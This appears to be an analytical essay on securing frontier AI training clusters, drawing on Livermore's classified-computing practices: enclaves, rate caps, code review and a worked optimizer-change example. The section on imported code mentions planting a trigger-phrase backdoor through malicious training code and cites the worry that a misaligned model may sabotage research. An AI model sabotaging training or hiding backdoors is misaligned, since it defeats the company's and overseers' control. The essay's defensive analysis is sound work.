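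If a company keeps its methods secret, isolating only the weights leaves those methods exposed. The code would be on developers' machines, and people would discuss it in documents, messages and conversations. The 20 specialists who advised RAND rated leaks through people as highly feasible for every class of attacker. Those ratings are opinions rather than counts of real thefts, but they are plausible because a person can memorise a line of code and cannot memorise a set of weights. RAND mainly recommends limiting how many people and computers have a complete method. Against the most capable states, that could mean isolated buildings and restrictions on researchers' travel. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect such measures to disrupt research more than protecting weights does.

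The first assumption is therefore true of weights but often false of methods. Livermore's arrangement, in which outside partners can work on the code, suits a company that only needs to keep its weights secret, but a company with valuable methods needs something like the draft SL5 standard, which also puts the programmers inside the outer boundary.

### Small models as stand-in problems

Outside the enclave, a programmer can test training code on a small model, much as a weapons programmer tests code on a stand-in problem. A weapons stand-in can be harmless even when it is very large, as with Livermore's unclassified mixing problem for Ares, which had 97.5 billion cells. A small model is a safe substitute for a large one mainly because it is small, so tests on it can miss the many training faults that come from size.

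*On the Design of Qwen3.8-Next Architecture* (2026) reports that models with trillions of weights run into stability problems "entirely absent in smaller-scale experiments". A common symptom is a sudden spike in the loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts text. DeepSeek's engineers could restore a copy of the model saved before a spike, but this did not stop the spikes from coming back. *Characterization and Mitigation of Training Instabilities in Microscaling Formats* (2025) reports that when numbers were stored with less precision, instabilities appeared mainly in larger models that had trained for longer, and the affected runs did not recover.

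Results from small models can also mislead programmers about which settings to use. *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape* (2026) compares nine combinations of settings for DPO, a way of adjusting a finished model to favor better answers over worse ones, on Qwen3 models of several sizes. The rankings of the settings for models of 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters agreed fairly well with each other, but they correlated negatively with every ranking for models of 4 to 14 billion.

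Some faults come from defective chips, which can return a wrong number without reporting an error. Google estimated that this happened every week or two while it trained its Gemini model, according to *LLM-PRISM* (2026). *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) describes a recurring training job at Meta on about 32,000 GPUs, in which silent errors and other numerical faults caused 37 interruptions. Engineers traced them to seven machines, and some investigations took several days. In one case, which a test on other machines could not have revealed, 32 neighbouring parameters out of 2 trillion suddenly jumped by more than 10 million.

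Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) argue in *Small-Scale Experiments* that small tests seem unreliable largely because researchers tune them badly. They trained models of 4 to 34 million parameters and looked for a regular relation between size, data and loss. They could estimate the relation reliably with 256 combinations of settings at each size, but not with 16. Small models need a longer search because good settings are rarer for them. About 8 per cent of the combinations came close to the best result at 4 million parameters, compared with 28 per cent at 134 million.

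*Completed Hyperparameter Transfer across Modules, Width, Depth, Batch and Duration* (2025) supports the same view. Learning rates, which control how far each training step moves the weights, carried over to larger models with virtually no penalty when they were tuned on models of 136 million parameters or more. The DPO results may be less encouraging because they come from a later stage of training.

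This research supports choosing settings on small models, but it does not show that a run will stay stable at full size. The largest model on which Lourie and colleagues tested their predictions had 268 million parameters, and a trillion-parameter model is nearly 4,000 times larger. They warn that small errors compound when researchers extrapolate the loss to larger models.

Programmers can provoke some of the instabilities of a long, full-sized run in a much smaller model by making the test harsher. Qwen's developers did this by holding the learning rate at a multiple of its best value, such as twice, instead of gradually lowering it as in a normal run. They then confirmed the result in the production run, a step that a company with an enclave would have to do inside the enclave.

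El Capitan ran unclassified problems at full size before it moved to the classified network. A company could likewise train a throwaway model on public data across its whole cluster before bringing in any valuable weights. That would expose many faulty chips and network problems, but it wouldn't test code written after the cluster was isolated, and a short trial would miss faults that appear weeks into a run. Tests outside the enclave can catch ordinary programming mistakes and weed out poor ideas, but the final test of a major change has to take place inside it.

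### Imported code that can change the weights

Livermore's published rules make the sender responsible for the safety of an import, and rely on strict release controls to make theft difficult. In an AI cluster, the outbound rate cap provides similar protection against theft.

The cap does not protect against sabotage. Designers can repeat a spoiled simulation because it normally leaves its input deck unchanged, but a training program is meant to change the weights. A few malicious lines of code could train a model to behave normally until a particular phrase appears in its input, and later models built from it might inherit the behaviour.

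The company can restore a saved copy of the weights, but only if somebody notices the damage. Even accidental faults can escape the usual measurements. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) describes "dead experts", parts of a model that had stopped contributing although the routine statistics on routing still looked healthy. A saboteur could choose damage that the company's measurements would not show.

Somebody other than the sender has to check the code. The draft SL5 standard requires tests and a signature for this reason, but AI companies now produce code faster than people can comfortably read it. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, Claude models wrote more than 80 per cent of the code merged into the company's codebase as of May 2026. Anthropic's leaders have put the share at 90 per cent or more, counting scripts and experimental code. In the second quarter of 2026, a typical engineer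 there merged eight times as much code a day as in 2024.

Anthropic cautions that the eightfold rise almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. But a reviewer's workload depends on the number of lines, whether or not they are useful. Suppose, for illustration, that a programmer used to merge 100 lines a day and a colleague can carefully review 300 lines an hour. The review used to take 20 minutes a day. With eight times as much code, or 800 lines, it takes 2 hours and 40 minutes. Anthropic describes human code review as "a new bottleneck".

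Other companies have the same difficulty. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, analysed records of software work at 718 firms. After firms adopted AI coding agents, the number of lines written rose by 30 per cent, but reviews took longer, more changes needed revision, and the amount of finished software did not rise significantly. Kerner (2026), in *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code*, reports a survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders in which only 26 per cent were very confident that they understood AI-written changes as thoroughly as human-written ones. A company that sells AI code review sponsored the survey, but Chen and Stratton's records also point to a shortage of review.

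AI could review the code as well as write it. In the survey, 47 per cent said that their organisations relied on coding agents to review code the agents had written. Anthropic has a Claude reviewer read every proposed change, and estimates that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its claude.ai website. This is useful because the company's own engineers had missed those bugs, but the reviewer would still have missed about two-thirds of them. The bugs were also mistakes in a running service, which may be easier to find than hidden sabotage. A model that reviews its own code may also repeat the error of judgement it made when writing it. A company could reduce this risk by using a different model as the reviewer and having a person read the most sensitive parts.

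Livermore's rule also depends on trusting the sender, who holds a clearance and can lose it. There is no comparable vetting for AI agents, and Thiergart and colleagues warn that a misaligned or compromised model may try to sabotage research.

The most practical way to reduce the burden is to import less code. The draft SL5 standard calls for only the minimum necessary software in a weight enclave, so most AI-written code, such as scripts that draw charts or run small experiments, never needs to enter. Suppose a company merges 1,000 changes a week and 20 affect programs in the enclave. If two people spend an hour each on a change, reviewing those 20 takes 40 person-hours a week, while reviewing all 1,000 would take 2,000. The saving would shrink if the enclave's programs shared many libraries with the company's other software, because changes to those libraries would need the full review too.

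### What people can read and what a cap can limit

A classifier at Livermore can handle a short table of results, but a training cluster produces far more data. Salpekar and colleagues estimate that a job on 100,000 GPUs has a failure every 18 minutes, or 80 a day. Meta's diagnostic tool collects records from each GPU every 5 to 20 seconds, and the records typically take up less than 1 megabyte per GPU. One full set from 100,000 GPUs could therefore approach 100 gigabytes. Sending that much over a 1-megabit-per-second connection would take about nine days, and printing it as text would take about 50 million pages.

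Meta's tool would also suit an enclave. It analyses the records on the cluster and identifies the faulty machine in under 5 seconds. When engineers deliberately caused about 1,500 failures in jobs that used hundreds of GPUs, it identified the right machine 97.8 per cent of the time. A machine's name is short enough for a person to read and to fit under any cap. But the company would have to approve the tool before the failure happened, and a new kind of fault might still require a skilled person inside.

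Measurements raise a different problem, because an AI company has no federal guide that lists which facts are secret. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect formal classification of information starting at the third of their five levels, but leave each company to decide which methods to protect. Even an ordinary test score can help a rival, who may be able to infer part of a model's design from published benchmark results or the speed of its answers. A company would have to write its own guide and decide, for example, whether staff may release a model's final loss but not the statistics for each layer.

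A model's answers are even harder to judge in bulk, because they have no fixed format and an answer can be a program that somebody then runs. A file leaving the enclave may therefore put the network that receives it at risk. Livermore's classifiers check releases for secrets, but they don't have to check whether opening a table of results could compromise a computer.

The rate cap can replace human reading only for stopping the bulk theft of very large weights. The cap applies regardless of a file's label, so an insider who marked a file as harmless, as Lee did, would not get it out any faster.

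It cannot protect methods, because some fit in a few characters, such as DeepSeek's limit of −10 to 10. This matters less at the edge of the enclave than at the outer boundary. Many programmers on the SL5 network wrote the code and already know its methods, so sending them a method from the enclave may reveal little, except where the company keeps its teams apart.

Someone has to judge a file's contents before it crosses the outer boundary to people and computers without such access. The draft SL5 standard does not yet have a release procedure for that boundary. Livermore's procedure would be a reasonable starting point, since it locks the file during review and has a second person confirm the decision, but it would be practical only if few files had to leave.

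### One change to an optimizer, from draft to loss curve

An optimizer is the part of a training program that calculates how to adjust each weight after the model processes a batch of data. AdamW has long been the usual choice for language models. Suppose a programmer has an idea for a better optimizer and writes it in 200 lines of code, at a company that follows the draft SL5 standard with a cap of 1 megabit per second. The times in this example are estimates, except for the import time, which comes from Livermore's one-way link.

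The programmer writes the code on the network outside the enclave. If the idea works, it may be a valuable method, so the company gives access to the project only to people who need it.

The programmer next tests both optimizers on small models, and has to tune the old one as carefully as the new one. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and colleagues, 2025) found that adjusting only the learning rate in a widely used AdamW recipe could double its speed, so a new optimizer may look faster only because the old one was badly tuned. Following Lourie and colleagues, the programmer tries 256 combinations of settings for each optimizer. A model of 4 million parameters trains in under an hour on one GPU, so the 512 runs take at most about 8 hours on 64 GPUs.

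The tests have to cover several model sizes. Wen and colleagues found that the fastest new optimizers were 1.4 times as fast as AdamW at 0.1 billion parameters but only 1.1 times as fast at 1.2 billion. A programmer who tested only the smaller size would expect to save about 29 per cent of the training but would save only about 9 per cent at the larger size. Each run also has to continue to the end, because the loss curves of two optimizers can cross as the learning rate falls. A final stress test at twice the best learning rate may reveal instability.

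The programmer then asks for a signature. *Navigating LLM Valley* (2026), a survey of optimizers, recommends that researchers report the settings they tried, the number of trials for each optimizer and how they picked the winner. The same record would let a reviewer judge whether the change deserves time on the large model. Two people, with help from an AI reviewer, read the 200 lines to check that the optimizer calculates what its author intended and does nothing else, such as opening unrelated files or writing extra data into the logs.

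After the import, the enclave's computers verify the signature. The team then repeats one of the small tests inside before running the new code on the valuable weights. Meta has a form of training that produces identical weights each time, which Salpekar and colleagues use to find faulty machines. It requires the same data in the same order and is somewhat slower. If the company ran the test this way on matching chips and software, the checksum of the resulting weights should be the same inside and outside. A mismatch would suggest a damaged chip or a difference between the two systems.

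The team then tries the optimizer on a copy of the large model and leaves the original alone. A new fault is quite possible at this stage. *Step 3.5 Flash* reports occasional numerical failures when one step of Muon, a newer optimizer, ran at reduced precision. The team therefore needs to measure the optimizer and individual experts as well as the overall loss.

Finally, the programmer wants to see the loss curve. For a trial of 10,000 steps, a file with a step number and a loss on each line is about 120 kilobytes and takes about a second to send under the cap. The draft does not require anyone to read the file, which would fill about 60 pages and take two hours to read at two minutes a page. If the company wanted a person to read it, the team could shorten it to one page by dividing the run into 100 intervals and giving the average and highest loss in each, rounded to three digits. Averages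 alone could hide a brief spike.

| Step | Main check | Likely delay (estimate) |
|---|---|---|
| Write the change outside the enclave | Only people who need the method can see it | 1 day |
| Test it on small models | Equal tuning, several sizes, a stress test | 4 days |
| Review and sign it | Two readers and an AI reviewer | 1 day |
| Import it | The enclave's computers verify the signature | 15 minutes |
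| Repeat a small test inside | The checksum matches the one from outside | 2 hours |
| Try it on a copy of the large model | Measurements of loss, optimizer and experts | 7 days |
| Release the loss curve | The cap, and a reader if the company wants one | 1 second to 2 hours |

If nothing goes wrong, the change takes about 13 days. Crossing the boundary takes one to two of those days. Most of that time is spent waiting for a signature, and a company without an enclave might have part of the same wait for ordinary code review.

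Diagnosing a failure can require several imports. If the loss spikes at step 6,000, the loss curve shows when the fault occurred but not whether the optimizer, the data or a chip caused it. Programmers may not type commands in the enclave, so each new diagnostic program needs its own review and signature, and five of them would add about five days. As with the weapons codes, these repeated trips across the boundary take far more time than a single import.

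The team can save much of this time by getting its diagnostic programs signed together with the optimizer and switching them on when needed. Some repairs can also be automatic. When DeepSeek's software detects a spike, it rolls training back a short way, turns on the precomputed routing for a while, and then returns to normal training. Each addition gives the reviewers more code to read before the first run, so the team has to guess which faults are likely.

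### Which practices transfer

| Laboratory practice | For an AI cluster | Reason or change needed |
|---|---|---|
| Keep secret values in a file that exists only inside | Transfers | It works for weights and tuned settings |
| Correct the main copy outside, then import it again | Transfers | The next import would otherwise undo the correction |
| Run harmless problems at full size before isolating the machine | Transfers | A throwaway model can expose hardware faults |
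| Lock a file while someone other than the requester reviews it | Transfers | It suits code going in as well as files coming out |
| Test on a stand-in problem | Needs changing | Use several model sizes and a stress test, then a trial inside |
| Let the sender vouch for an import | Needs changing | Require independent tests, a reader and a signature |
| Copy every change inward automatically | Needs changing | Copy only signed versions into the enclave |
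| Judge releases against a written guide | Needs changing | The company has to write the guide itself |
| Have people read every release | Does not transfer to the enclave | Use a cap there, and keep human review for the outer boundary |
| Let outside partners work on the code | Does not transfer if the methods are secret | The partners would learn the methods |
| Rely on the clearance of whoever sends the code | Does not transfer to AI-written code | An agent has no clearance, and its human supervisor may not have read every line |

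The written guide would need the most new work. The Department of Energy can take up to 90 days to decide whether a new fact is classified, which is tolerable for weapon information that may stay secret for decades, but an AI method may lose its value in weeks. A company that copied the federal timetable would sometimes still be deciding whether to protect a method after its rivals had discovered it, and its programmers would have to treat the method as secret in the meantime. It would do better to name a person who can decide within a day and to give each decision an expiry date.
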